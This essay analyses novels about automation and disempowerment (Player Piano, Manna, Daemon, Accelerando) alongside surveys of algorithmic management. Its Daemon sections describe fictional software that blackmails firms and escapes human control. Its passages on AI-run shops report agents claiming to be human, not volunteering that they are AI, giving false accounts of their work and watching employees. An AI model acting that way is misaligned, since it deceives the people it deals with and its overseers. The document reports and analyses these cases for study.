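No machine in *Player Piano* owns anything or trades for itself. When Halyard speaks of taxes on the machines, he means taxes on the firms that own them. EPICAC sets every price in the country but buys and sells nothing, and it depends on people to supply it with facts. The President wonders whether he can just talk to it, but its chief engineer says questions have to go in through the proper equipment. The people of Homestead therefore never have to bid against machines for land, food or electricity, and the novel doesn't depict what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment.

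Vonnegut also gives little reason why the payments should continue. The people of Homestead can't strike, and their votes don't change what EPICAC and the planning board decide. They can still riot, and the managers clearly know it, since they post armed guards at the Works and soldiers get no weapons until they are abroad. But those soldiers are displaced workers themselves, so a government that depends on them has some reason to keep their families fed. The governments in Čapek's play buy Robots as soldiers. If Ilium's engineers automated the Army too, Homestead would depend on the goodwill of the managers and engineers across the river.

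## Software that manages people before it replaces them: Brain's Manna

Marshall Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, begins his novella *Manna* (2003) with a fast-food chain that dismisses its managers and keeps the people who make the burgers. A program called Manna takes over from the managers. It runs on a PC in the back corner of a restaurant in Cary, North Carolina, where the narrator, fifteen-year-old Jacob, works. In Ilium, by contrast, the machinists lose their jobs first, and the managers stay on with less and less to decide.

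### One instruction at a time

The chain, Burger-G, wants all its restaurants to be as good as its best ones, because one bad visit can put a customer off the whole chain. Manna gets the information a manager would need from a few cheap sources. The cash registers show how many customers are coming through, so Manna can predict when the bins will fill up and the toilets will need cleaning. The time clock shows who is at work, and customers press a button if they see a mess. Each employee wears a headset that reports their position and plays Manna's synthesised voice.

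Manna breaks every job into steps and gives them out one by one. It tells an employee cleaning the restroom to put a warning cone outside the door. She does it, says "OK", and hears the next step. When she has finished, Manna sends a colleague to inspect the floor and the mirrors. The software doesn't need much intelligence for this, because it only has to keep track of what needs doing and in what order, while people do all the seeing and handling.

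The crew quite like it. The work gets easier, Manna never shouts, and Jacob finds that the day goes faster if he turns off his brain. His father, who comes in for lunch, tells him he is "nothing but a piece of a robot". It takes about three months to fix the bugs, and by then the staff's performance has nearly doubled. Burger-G installs Manna nationwide, and the other chains follow because they have to compete, as the manufacturers do in *Erewhon*.

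### What Burger-G saves

Burger-G has 1,000 restaurants. Manna lets it cut more than 3,000 of its higher-paid staff, mostly managers and assistant managers, which saves nearly $100 million a year:

$100 million ÷ 3,000 = about $33,000 per manager

This cost is believable for a job a step or two above the crew. At $5.15 an hour, the federal minimum wage in 2003, a full-time employee earned about $10,700 a year. The figures also work out to three managers per restaurant, which matches Brain's description of a store manager and a couple of assistants. He later says the chain has "hundreds of stores", which fits less well. The calculation leaves out the cost of Manna itself, and it apparently leaves nobody in charge to deal with problems such as a fight between customers.

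Burger-G saves another $150 million by matching staff to demand and getting more work out of the crew. That is $150,000 per restaurant, or about 29,000 hours of work at the minimum wage. Brain puts a typical restaurant at 50 employees. If they average 25 hours a week, they work 65,000 hours a year, so Manna would have cut about 45% of their hours. This agrees with the claim that performance nearly doubled, since people who work 1.8 times as fast need only 55% of the time.

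The figures are consistent, but they don't support Jacob's summary that the first wave of robots replaced middle management and left the burger flippers alone. The hours lost across the chain equal about 22,000 part-time jobs, seven times the number of managers who lost their jobs.

In Brain's story, the savings also go straight to profit, and Joe Garcia, the founder, gives himself a big raise. Burger-G could keep the money for a while because it moved first. Once every rival has Manna, though, competition ought to force Burger-G to pass much of the $250 million on to customers through lower prices, which Brain never mentions.

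### Blacklists and the minimum wage

Brain then takes Manna through a series of upgrades. Version 2.0 phones employees to remind them of their shifts and calls in replacements. Version 3.0 can fire people. A man who is late for the third time works normally for half an hour before Manna directs him to the back of the store, where a security guard is waiting with the papers. In version 4.0, Manna can hire contractors. If the parking lot needs new lines, the software collects bids from the Manna systems of local firms, checks their references, negotiates and pays a deposit, all in under ten seconds.

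Version 4.0 also times every task. Manna tells someone who takes 4 minutes 10 seconds that the industry average is 3 minutes 30, and it fires anyone who lags consistently. Brain compares this to speeding up an assembly line. The pace would also rise without anyone deciding to raise it, because firing the slowest workers shortens the average that the rest are measured against.

The Manna systems share performance records, and by this point in the story they manage about half of all American workers. Someone Manna has fired for lateness may find that nobody else will hire them. Manna can therefore call people in at ten minutes' notice, and they can rarely refuse.

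Everyone with a headset earns the minimum wage, which Brain attributes to workers' weak bargaining power. They can take the minimum or get nothing, because many people are unemployed and the next employer uses Manna too. The wage ceiling can't explain the low pay, since no machine can yet mop a floor.

Brain's story seems to explain only partly why employers don't compete for the best staff. Shared records would let a firm find the fastest cleaner in town, and it would normally gain by offering her slightly more than her current wage. Brain's best answer is that Manna moves the skill out of the worker and into the software. Hospitals in the story split heart surgery into parts, so that technicians can open and close the chest at much lower cost while one surgeon oversees several operations. If almost anyone can do a job after a day with the headset, no worker is worth poaching. That seems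 right for emptying bins, but some people would surely still stock shelves much faster than others, and it is hard to believe that none of the fast ones ever gets a raise.

### From headsets to terrafoam

In *Manna*, people keep their jobs because robots can't see. About a decade after the first restaurant, a chip company starts selling a vision module for $8,000, and within a year hundreds of manufacturers are showing prototype robots. At the 2003 minimum wage, $8,000 pays for about 1,550 hours of work, or nine months of full-time work. A robot running sixteen hours a day works that many hours in a little over three months. The rest of the robot costs money too, but the wage ceiling has clearly started to fall for almost every job that people do with their hands and eyes.

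Manna has already done much of what is needed to replace the workers it manages. A company that wants to automate a cleaner's job normally has to find out what the cleaner does all day, but Burger-G already has every step written out, with average times. Within two years Burger-G is testing a restaurant without staff on the original site in Cary, and Manna gives robots the same sort of instructions it gave people. About half of American workers are in low-paid service jobs that the robots can do.

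Jacob lasts longer than most, first as a teacher and then as a school administrator. In Brain's fourth chapter, Manna fires him on a Friday afternoon. Its data show that his bank balance is close to zero, that he can't pay the rent and that nobody has offered to take him in, so two robots put him on a bus to a welfare block. The blocks are named after terrafoam, the cheap fired clay that robots build them from. Jacob gets a bunk in a windowless 5-by-10-foot room. Each building held 76,800 people until the government began doubling that by adding bunk beds. The food is acceptable. Residents can go for walks, but robots politely turn them back at an invisible boundary, once citing a supposed rabid dog, and inject anyone who keeps going.

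The people of Homestead in *Player Piano* can still riot, and their government needs them as soldiers. Brain's Americans have lost both kinds of leverage. Cameras and microphones cover nearly every public space, the police jail people for talking about a protest, and the security forces are robots. Only candidates backed by the rich can get on the ballot. The wealthy don't want to see homeless people, so the poor get the cheapest food and housing that will keep them alive. Some residents suspect the authorities are putting contraceptives in the river.

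The story's explanation also changes here. Until the robots arrive, each firm is only trying to keep up with its rivals, and nobody has to want the result. In the terrafoam housing, a ruling class deliberately confines everyone else.

### The Australia Project

Two well-dressed women visit Jacob in terrafoam and tell him he can leave. His father once bought two shares in 4GC, Inc., which entitle Jacob and a friend to live in Australia. In the story, a programmer, Eric Renson, sells a billion of these shares at $1,000 each, raising $1 trillion. For $250 billion, he buys 1.5 million square miles of the outback, about half the continent. He also buys mines and companies around the world and builds automated factories that make robots. Later the Australians decide to merge their country with the Project.

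Every citizen gets 1,000 credits a week, whether or not they do anything. An outfit costs 6 credits, and most housing costs between 100 and 500 a week. The women insist that everything is free, and that the credits only make sure everyone takes an equal share of finite things such as electricity. In practice, credits work like money. Citizens who want something big can pool their credits, and in Brain's sixth chapter millions do this to get space elevators built.

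The citizens are owners and buyers, and their spending still influences what gets produced. They work only if they want to, and many do. Some invent things, others form bands, and Jacob ends up growing his own food in a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg.

The robots in both countries do the same work. One of the women tells Jacob that he is in terrafoam because of the American "ownership model," which leaves everyone at the mercy of a small group that owns all the resources. Brain's main claim is that who owns the machines determines how automation turns out for people.

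To test this with Burger-G's figures, suppose the chain's 50,000 crew members had owned it when Manna arrived. On the assumptions above, each would have lost about $3,000 a year in wages and gained $5,000 in profit, and ended up with roughly 30% more income for 45% fewer hours. The software and the savings are the same as in Brain's version, and only the owners differ. The managers would still have lost out, because a $5,000 share of the profits doesn't replace a $33,000 salary. The crew would also still have worn the headsets, unless they had voted to take them off and accepted the cost.

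### Problems with the utopia

The first difficulty is that the Project costs about $600 billion for a billion citizens, or $600 each for mines, factories, housing and everything else. That is enough only if robots can build more robots from materials the Project already owns, so that the money pays for the first few factories and they make the rest. The Project therefore depends on self-replicating robots at least as much as on fair ownership.

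People also had to buy in before they lost their wages, and nobody in terrafoam has $1,000. The world had over six billion people when Brain was writing, so a billion shares would leave out most of them. Jacob's roommate, Burt, often points out that billions of people were living on a dollar or two a day while Jacob's family had a swimming pool. A share would have cost one of those people between one and three years' income. Burt gets out because Jacob has a spare share, but the other residents of their building stay there. Everyone inside the Project is equal, but admission depends on having had a relative with the savings and foresight to buy a share.

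Citizens order goods, talk to one another and watch films through an implant called Vertebrane. A robot surgeon replaces three vertebrae in the neck with a computer that connects to the spinal cord and the main sensory nerves. The system records everything the person senses and does, and robot "referees" watch these feeds for broken rules. If someone runs at another person with a bat, a referee disconnects the attacker's brain from his muscles and takes control of his body. Shouting obscenities in public can also get a person detained.

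Jacob is alarmed, and Linda, his guide, assures him that Vertebrane is nothing like Manna. Manna gives orders, she says, while Vertebrane helps people when they ask. Her description fits the music and the directions but not the referees. The worst Manna did to Jacob's friends was fire them. Linda says it later used shock collars, but even those left people in control of their own arms.

In the final chapter, Jacob asks what would stop someone from turning the whole population into zombies. Linda replies that nobody can simply load a program into Vertebrane, because it learns as a mind does, evaluates what it learns, and has a stricter moral code than most people. This isn't very reassuring, since minds that evaluate what they learn still make mistakes, and con artists often fool them. Linda also says that the citizens make the rules. But if the referees ever stopped following those rules,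 the citizens could do nothing about it. They would still have 1,000 credits a week each, but they would be permanently disempowered in the sense used in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

Shared ownership doesn't require the implants, so a reader can accept Brain's argument about who should own the robots and still reject the implants.

### Algorithmic management in real workplaces

Brain originally dated the first Manna restaurant to 2010 and terrafoam to 2050, but later removed the years. Employers now use software for much of what Manna does in the early chapters, a practice known as algorithmic management. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on an OECD survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered 15 kinds of tool, including ones that draw up schedules, give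 instructions, track location, measure work speed and penalise poor performance.

According to the OECD, 90% of managers in the United States said their firm had at least one of these tools, and more than three-quarters reported ten or more. The share with at least one averaged 79% across the four European countries and was 40% in Japan. The definition is too broad for these figures to show a spread like Manna's, because it includes programs that only draw up the weekly rota or collect data on workers.

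Surveying workers gives much lower figures. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, use phone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries, from late 2024 and early 2025. Several of their questions correspond closely to something Manna does:

| What the software does | Share of EU workers |
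|---|---|
| Sets working hours or shifts | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Compares workers with a benchmark | 12% |
| Gives instructions | 10% |
| Cancels work because of poor ratings | 7% |
| Sets the pace | 5% |

The surveys' results differ partly because they count different things. The OECD counts a firm as an adopter if it uses one tool in one department, even if most of its staff never deal with it. Workers may also not know that software drew up their rota. Only about 2% of EU workers are subject to all the main forms of digital monitoring and algorithmic management at once, which is roughly Jacob's situation at Burger-G.

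Brain seems to have picked the wrong industry to start with, at least for Europe. In hotels and restaurants, software often evaluates staff but seldom directs them. Software directs workers most often in transport, and also does so often in health care and manufacturing. People in elementary occupations, such as cleaners, are among the least affected, probably because many of them don't use a digital device at work. Brain's headset was a better guess, since workers whose only digital tool is a mobile device are subject to more kinds of algorithmic management than any other group.

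Countries also differ a good deal. Software assigns tasks to 40% of workers in Poland, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025). Spain and Poland stand out even after allowing for industry and occupation, and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues note that both have many temporary and insecure jobs. They suggest that labour-market institutions may matter, which would support Brain's view that technology alone doesn't determine the outcome.

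The misery in his second chapter has less support. Across the EU, the correlations between algorithmic management and working conditions are tiny. The correlation with autonomy is −0.04, and the largest, with night work, is 0.07. These raw correlations don't account for differences between industries and can't show causation. But the small group of workers under every form of monitoring and management reports more stress and less autonomy. The European Parliament's research service also finds that such tools often make work more intense (EPRS, 2025).

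The biggest difference from *Manna* is that the managers are still there. EPRS finds that most of the tools assist human managers rather than fully automate their decisions. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions, and only 14% reported tools that penalise poor performance, against 23% for tools that reward good work. The managers' most common worry, raised by 28%, was that it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision. But a survey of managers can't reach anyone who has already lost the job to a program, so it would probably miss the early stages of what happens at Burger-G.

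People who find work through online platforms are closer to Jacob's position. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* describes a European survey of these workers in which three-quarters reported constant time tracking, two-thirds said their communications were monitored, and half reported screen surveillance.

No survey here describes a shared blacklist like Manna's, but shared screening software may have a similar effect. If many employers buy the same software, a person it scores badly can be shut out of all of them without any employer seeing another's records. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) cites a press account of a Stanford study of 4 million job applications, which one company's algorithm had screened for 156 employers. The study found a "systemic rejection rate" of 10%, which apparently means that one applicant in ten was turned down everywhere they applied. The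 figure is third-hand, and human recruiters would have rejected some of these applicants too.

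## Software that hires people and takes over firms: Suarez's Daemon

Burger-G owns Manna, so Burger-G's owners get the savings. In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon*, the software that gives people orders has no living owner. Suarez, who designed databases for companies, self-published the book in 2006 under his name spelled backwards, and a large publisher reissued it in 2009. *Freedom™* (2010) completes the story. In Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, he said that he had always thought of the two as one book, and that he split them because nobody would buy a self-published novel of more than a thousand pages.

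### A program that reads the news

Matthew Sobol, who made a fortune designing online games, dies of brain cancer at 34. In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background and acts when some condition is met. Sobol's daemon monitors the news for his obituary. When the obituary appears, the daemon moves tens of millions of dollars from his bank accounts to offshore ones, and booby traps kill former colleagues who helped write the program without knowing its purpose.

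The Daemon can do all this without being intelligent. In an interview with Frank Rieger that appears in P2P Foundation's *Daemon*, Suarez describes it as "a logic tree", meaning a large set of conditions with an action attached to each. At the start it has three goals, which are to infect corporate networks, to find human followers and to manage what the followers do. It manages them with a simple loop:

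1. It sets someone a task and offers a reward or makes a threat.
2. It scans public news feeds for signs that the person has done it.
3. If the signs appear, it moves on to whatever comes next in the script.

Suppose the task were to burn down a warehouse (an invented example). To confirm it was done, the program would only need to find a news report with the right address and the word "fire" in it, because people do everything that takes understanding.

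Many of these people come from Sobol's games, which secretly test players for skill and personality. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cybersecurity Canon* (2014) describes the test that Brian Gragg, an identity thief, has to pass. He cracks the password of a wireless network at a remote building, takes over one machine there and uses it to reach a second, all with methods that would have worked in 2006. The Daemon rewards him by making him one of its most powerful operatives. Another recruit is a convicted killer. The Daemon gets him out of prison and finds his missing son. Operatives wear glasses that overlay information on the real world, including each member's level, from 1 to 200.

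The program rewards recruits with real money and real power over others, and a reviewer of the novel on the website Fourmilab doubts that such a program would run short of volunteers. Hibbert (2012), in *Daemon & Freedom*, dislikes much of the story but finds the recruitment plausible. Some recruits assume on thin evidence that the network shares their values. Others are desperate for a job or for somewhere to belong, and so ignore their qualms about building weapons.

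### How it takes control of companies

The Daemon pays its operatives with money it extorts from companies. Its worms get into the computer systems of thousands of firms, often with help from employees who resent years of layoffs and benefit cuts. The executives then receive a video in which Sobol explains that his program now runs their IT. He says business will go on as before, but the program will erase the company's data if they contact the authorities. Firms that resist lose all their data, including backups, while the rest pay the Daemon a small share of their revenue.

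Accepting makes sense for an individual firm. Suppose a company sells $1 billion of goods a year, makes $100 million in profit, and has to hand over 1% of its revenue (the percentage is a guess). It loses $10 million, or a tenth of its profit, whereas refusing could end the business. Sobol also points out that firms that comply will take customers from those that don't, so a company whose competitor refuses might come out ahead.

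An ordinary blackmailer who carries out his threat loses his income and attracts the police, so a victim might reasonably refuse to pay. The Daemon's threat is more believable because the program carries it out automatically, and the only person who could have been arrested or bargained with is dead.

The government is stuck for the same reason. In the second chapter of *Freedom™* (published in German as *Darknet*), the heads of the American security agencies meet their private contractors to discuss the Daemon. The director of the National Security Agency can't understand how something with the intelligence of a tapeworm has managed so much. They agree not to attack it yet, because an attack would make it destroy the infected firms' data. Meanwhile, the contractors are passing off videos of the Daemon's killing machines as advertising for a video game, because the stock market would panic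 if investors learned that the Daemon was real.

Ordinary employees of the infected firms keep their jobs, and customers notice nothing. Executives keep their titles and still choose the products, but they can no longer refuse the program's instructions. Shareholders still own the firms on paper, but part of the revenue now pays for a private army they have never heard of. Some executives come to accept the arrangement. Sixteen multinationals, citing their own status as legal persons, sue the US government for the Daemon's right to exist because they think the Daemon will help them survive the coming chaos. A lobbyist whose clients hold large stakes in several of these firms protests that the managers have no right to do this. The director asks whether his clients have a controlling majority, and the lobbyist says it doesn't matter.

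### Two earlier stories about software that hands out errands

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an artificial intelligence recruits people through a human front. Case is a hacker who can't work because former employers damaged his nerves. A man called Armitage pays for the repair, but also has sacs of toxin put into Case's arteries that will undo the repair unless Case finishes a job in time. Armitage works for Wintermute, an AI belonging to a rich family's company. Wintermute wants to merge with a second AI, which the law forbids and its own design prevents, so it needs people to break the locks. Case is paid after the job is done.

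In Bruce Sterling's short story "Maneki Neko" (1998), software organises people through unpaid favours. Tsuyoshi Shimizu, who lives in Tokyo, does small favours when his pocket computer suggests them, such as giving a coffee to a stranger, and other strangers do favours for him. An American prosecutor who has attacked one of these networks finds that people she has never met keep making her life difficult in minor ways. They don't have to know why, because the software only has to send each of them a small, harmless-looking request.

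Like Case, Suarez's operatives are paid and threatened, and like Tsuyoshi, they often do one small part of a larger operation they can't see. In Gibson's novel, the manipulation depends on a mind that understands Case well enough to use him. The systems in Sterling's and Suarez's stories work without such a mind, and Suarez's is more alarming because it can pay and punish people. Wintermute needs its crew for only one job, while the Daemon's workforce keeps growing.

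### The parallel economy in Freedom™

The first recruits are mostly misfits and criminals, and their workshops convert cars and motorcycles into weapons. In the second book, millions of ordinary people join the operatives' network, the Darknet, and use it to build local economies called holons. Kevin Carson's review, on the same P2P Foundation page, quotes a farmer outside Greeley, Iowa, who raises cattle on prairie grass and gets electricity from two ten-kilowatt wind turbines. The town makes electronics, tools and precision parts in small workshops, and the farms supply it with food and raw materials. The Darknet has its own currency, and the novel opens with that currency's exchange rate against the dollar, along with the price of gold and an unemployment rate of 16.3%.

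In Greeley, people work, own their farms and workshops, and buy from one another. They also regain some control over management. As operatives rise through the levels, they can set tasks and add to the program's logic, so by the time it has millions of followers it is no longer the program Sobol wrote. Suarez told Rieger that the Daemon measures success by its members' up or down votes. Near the end, Gragg keeps killing after the battle is won, and after a flood of bad ratings he falls from level 56 to level 10.

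Brain's Australia Project gives people shares in robots that do the work, while Suarez's holons give them small-scale work that they control. The holons are less efficient, because a region that makes its own tools, food and power gives up much of the gain from buying each wherever it is cheapest. The people of Greeley would probably be poorer than their neighbours in a normal year. Suarez accepts this, and told Time that "we need a little bit of inefficiency" because a civilisation full of single points of failure can collapse when something unexpected happens.

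The Darknet isn't a democracy, even though its members vote. Suarez says the system "will kill you if you try to wreck" it. At the end, Sobol's recorded avatar offers to give up the Daemon's power, and the decision falls to Pete Sebeck, a detective whom the program framed for its crimes and then sent on a quest to find out whether people deserve their freedom. He lets the Daemon continue. He may well be right, but nobody elected him, and the story gives the public no later chance to reverse his decision. The review of *Freedom™* in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011) leaves open whether the result is a utopia or a dark age in which people are "peripherals" of a computing network with aims they can't understand.

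### Suarez on bots

The idea came from Suarez's day job. He told Time that he would look at an algorithm his team was working on, notice that it "tells a thousand people what to do", and think how much someone could do unnoticed with such programs in the right places. He wrote a thriller because he doubted anyone would read a white paper, and used a pen name partly because he was working inside his clients' networks at the time.

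Saffo (2008), in *Daniel Suarez, "Daemon"*, summarised a talk that Suarez gave that August at the Long Now Foundation. Suarez (2008) argued that the takeover had already begun through simple programs he called bots, which help decide who gets a mortgage, collect tolls and watch the street through cameras. He considered them narrow AI at best, but compared them to parasites, which don't have to be smart to be dangerous. Stray wrote about the talk the next day in *Weak AI Will Win* and took its point to be that people can lose control long before any software becomes conscious.

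Suarez worried mainly about the people in charge of the bots. Automation lets a few people run things while everyone else loses the ability to make important decisions. At worst, nobody can control the bots any more, for instance because the only person who knows the password to a company's bot dies. In *Daemon*, Sobol brings about this worst case on purpose.

He told Time that the more efficient a system is, the fewer people it needs, and that this "goes counter to democracy". Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on the same link between being needed and having a say. As a remedy, Suarez proposed in the talk an encrypted network open only to verified humans, with tools for spotting bots and a few tame bots to help. This is close to the Darknet of the novels, but without the murders. When readers ask whether he really wants them to carry out Sobol's plan, he tells them to slow down.

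### The failures that Suarez cut

Reviewers who know software have trouble believing that the Daemon works so smoothly. Palo Alto Networks points out that Sobol has to predict his opponents' every major response over about three years. Fourmilab notes that companies don't open even a game to the public without extensive testing, whereas Sobol's far more complicated scheme has to work the first time. Hibbert finds it "completely unbelievable" that one person with a couple of helpers could do it. (A lone genius is convenient for a plot in any case.)

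Suarez replied to this kind of objection in the Rieger interview. He said the Daemon has no central core, so an error might be fatal to one thread or one follower without hurting the rest. That answers the objection for broken machines and lost copies, but a mistake in the logic would be in every copy. He also admitted that he had written scenes in which the program failed, including some where it left a follower stuck in a hopeless loop. He thought they were accurate but cut them because they slowed the story down.

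### AI agents that run shops

Since 2025, experiments with real businesses have produced many failures like these. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. According to the instructions in Willison's *Project Vend*, the model was the owner, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model could search the web, take notes, set prices and chat with customers.

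The Decoder reports that in a month-long trial the agent, nicknamed Claudius, sold goods below cost. According to Anthropic's account of the next phase, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The employees enjoyed provoking it, so they were probably harder to deal with than a normal shop's customers.

For the second phase Anthropic upgraded the model and gave Claudius a boss, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. The Decoder reported that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half, and the shop began to make money. It also reported serious flaws in how the agents behaved when left to themselves.

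In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a public shop with human staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease and told it to make a profit. Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* says that Luna told applicants it was an AI if they asked, but didn't always volunteer this. Andon Labs has since opened a café, and Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent there hired a barista without human help, from the job listing to the offer.

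So software can already do the Daemon's recruiting, at least for ordinary jobs at a small scale. Luna has been less successful at running the shop. It made a mess of the staff schedules and placed large orders for things nobody needed, including candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna gave false accounts of what it had done, watched the employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. That entry is an AI-written summary of news coverage, so the details need some caution.

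Particle.news, which only aggregates other outlets' stories, puts early spending on stock at about $15,000 and sales at about $2,000. The gap means little by itself, because any new shop buys stock before it sells much. Wages are a bigger problem. Two full-time workers on San Francisco's minimum wage of just over $19 an hour cost about $80,000 a year, before rent. If all of that has to come out of the $100,000, the shop needs healthy sales within its first year. Luna forecast a profit in three months, which the founders think unlikely.

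These results are weaker evidence against Suarez than they look, because the Daemon never tries to run a shop. It lets each firm's managers choose the products and set the prices, and takes a share of the revenue. That requires access and a believable threat, but very little business sense. The Daemon is also a logic tree, so customers can't talk it into a discount, as Anthropic's staff did with a language model, but it can only handle situations that its author foresaw.

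Suarez's program also has no one above it who can turn it off, and Andon Labs has not tried to reproduce that. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, but Fortune reports that the two shop workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. A copy of Andon Market's home page calls the shop San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique and carries a quotation signed "Luna, Owner". But Luna owns nothing, and Andon Labs can close the shop at any time.

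## An economy humans cannot join: Stross's Accelerando

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) imagines companies that, unlike Luna's shop, have no human owners, and follows them through the twenty-first century until their descendants are taking the solar system apart. *Asimov's SF Magazine* published the novel's nine linked stories between June 2001 and December 2004. They cover three generations of a quarrelsome family. Manfred Macx is an inventor, his daughter Amber rules a tiny state in orbit around Jupiter, and her son Sirhan runs a museum floating in Saturn's atmosphere.

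### Manfred's life without money

In "Lobsters", the first story, Manfred makes strangers rich by patenting ideas, signing the rights over to a foundation and telling businesspeople how to use them, without charging them. In return, a grateful consumer group pays for his hotel suite in Amsterdam, six airlines let him travel as if he worked for them, and law firms file his patents for free. He tells Pamela, his former fiancée, that resource allocation "isn't a problem anymore" and will be over within a decade.

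Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, connects Manfred's habits to an essay by Robert Levin, who used the word "agalmics" for the study of goods that aren't scarce. Levin's example is a programmer who gives away his source code. Both sides gain without payment, because the users get a program and he gets many people to find its bugs.

Pamela works for the US tax authorities, and she has a better case than Manfred admits. She puts his tax bill at about $12.4 million, roughly what he would owe if he came home and ran an ordinary company. She expects about 30% of Americans to be retired or casualties of the tech industry's decline within ten years, and accuses him of running away from supporting them. Manfred can live by giving ideas away because he is famous for having them. A retired machinist in New Jersey has nothing comparable to give, and no airline will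 fly him for free. Even Manfred has spent his assets by the seventh story.

Software has different worries about property. An artificial intelligence phones Manfred in Amsterdam and asks him to help it defect from the successor to the KGB. It taught itself English from children's television for fear of the licence terms on commercial translation software. As a human, it tells Manfred, you needn't worry about having a "cereal company repossess your small intestine". A mind that runs on other people's code could lose part of itself in a contract dispute.

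### Companies that own one another

In a news item in the same story, the companies formed when the US government broke up Microsoft have already automated their legal work. They set up subsidiaries, float them on the stock market and swap ownership so quickly that the target of a tax demand no longer exists when the demand arrives, though the same staff go on writing the same software in the same offices in Mumbai.

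Three years later, in "Troubadour", a lawyer wakes Manfred with a phone call about a company that he supposedly directs. Manfred looks it up and finds that its president, secretary and chair are three other companies, which own it in equal shares and whose regulations are a computer program. He is only a contractor who reports to the president. The company is part of his own web of robot companies, but he has never heard of it.

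In a simplified example of such a web (not from the novel), companies A, B and C each own half of the other two. When A makes a profit of $100, it pays $50 to B and $50 to C, which pass the money on to each other and back to A, so no person ever receives any. Only B and C can vote to replace A's managers, and A holds half the votes in each of them. If a program runs all three, no human manages or owns them.

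Machines still can't own property in this scheme, but the companies can, and software runs the companies. Many countries would block the scheme as he describes it because they require a company to have at least one human director. But a director who signs whatever the software gives him would satisfy the rule, and Suarez's blackmailed executives are close to that.

Manfred uses the web to hide from his creditors, but according to Marszalski he also wants it to solve the old problem of central planning, which is how to decide what everyone should produce. He has the Italian Communist Party in mind for a pilot project. The "interlocking unmanned companies" would work out the plan among themselves and trade with the outside world as ordinary firms do. Marszalski regards this as a thought exercise that Manfred leaves behind, but it looks more important in light of the later stories, where the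 system that ruins the market economy is also a set of allocation algorithms run by companies without people.

### How Economics 2.0 wins

That system is Economics 2.0, which appears in "Curator", the seventh story. Around mid-century, very large minds in the inner solar system invent a new theory of wealth that allocates resources better than markets do. Stross gives two reasons why it spreads.

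Economics 2.0 is more efficient than an ordinary market economy, which improves wastefully, by starting many firms and letting the bad ones fail. A market can also get stuck in an arrangement that no small change would improve, even though a much better one exists. Companies that adopt Economics 2.0 avoid this trial and error and "trade optimally" with each other. Stross doesn't explain how. He is assuming a lot, since a long-standing argument for markets is that no planner can know everything that millions of buyers and sellers know between them, and most of the later plot depends on this assumption.

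The other reason is a network effect, which means that a system becomes more useful to each member as more members join. If 100 firms can all trade with one another and 90 of them move to an incompatible system, each of the ten that stay behind goes from 99 possible trading partners to nine, without having done anything differently. Once enough firms have moved, even those that dislike the new system have to join it.

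Amber's state, the Ring Imperium, is late to move to Economics 2.0. It depends on exporting energy drawn from the orbit of a small moon of Jupiter, and it has to import minds. Amber's husband, Sadeq, a Muslim cleric, is still worrying about how to reconcile Economics 2.0 with Islamic rules on finance when the old economy disintegrates around them. Importing minds becomes too expensive, so in near-despair the couple have a child, Sirhan, to help populate the kingdom. They later separate, Amber goes bankrupt, and the empty habitat falls into Jupiter.

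Butler's manufacturers face the same pressure, but buying a machine doesn't change who they are. Stross's people can keep up only by altering their own minds, and they may not survive that.

### Speed, understanding and survival

Sirhan explains this at a dinner party inside the rib cage of a dinosaur skeleton. His guests are copies of his mother and her friends. They left on a tiny starship before the collapse to visit an alien machine near a distant brown dwarf, and have come back after 28 years. He wants to stop them from travelling on to the inner solar system. His explanation and a guide for newcomers in the next story, "Elector", together make three separate claims. People may be too slow for Economics 2.0, unable to understand its trades, or destroyed by joining it.

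The companies are fast. Some have bought the debts of the Amber who went bankrupt and sent bailiffs after the Amber who has returned. These bailiffs are limited liability companies that do their accounts every hour. Saturn is 1.5 billion kilometres from the sun, so a message from there to a trader near the sun would take about 83 minutes to arrive, and the reply would take another 83. The trader would have closed its books at least twice before the reply reached Saturn.

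But people in the novel can overcome their slowness by uploading, or running a copy of their mind on a computer. Sirhan says the early uploads could think faster than real time and copy themselves until they filled all the hardware available. They expected a boom and instead found that their labour was "a permanently deflating commodity". He doesn't explain this in detail, but the wage ceiling suggests one reason. If a good accountant can copy herself for the price of some computing time, nobody will pay any accountant much more than that, and that price falls as computers improve.

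The trades themselves are also strange and hard to understand. *Response, Part 1* (Stross, 2009), Stross's reply to a January 2009 seminar on his fiction at the blog Crooked Timber, describes money as a layer of indirection between barter transactions, like a pointer in a computer program, which can refer to any kind of data. A price shows how much a buyer will pay but not why. A shopper who buys a lemon for $2 reveals that it is worth at least that much to her, but not whether she wants it for a cake or for a cold.

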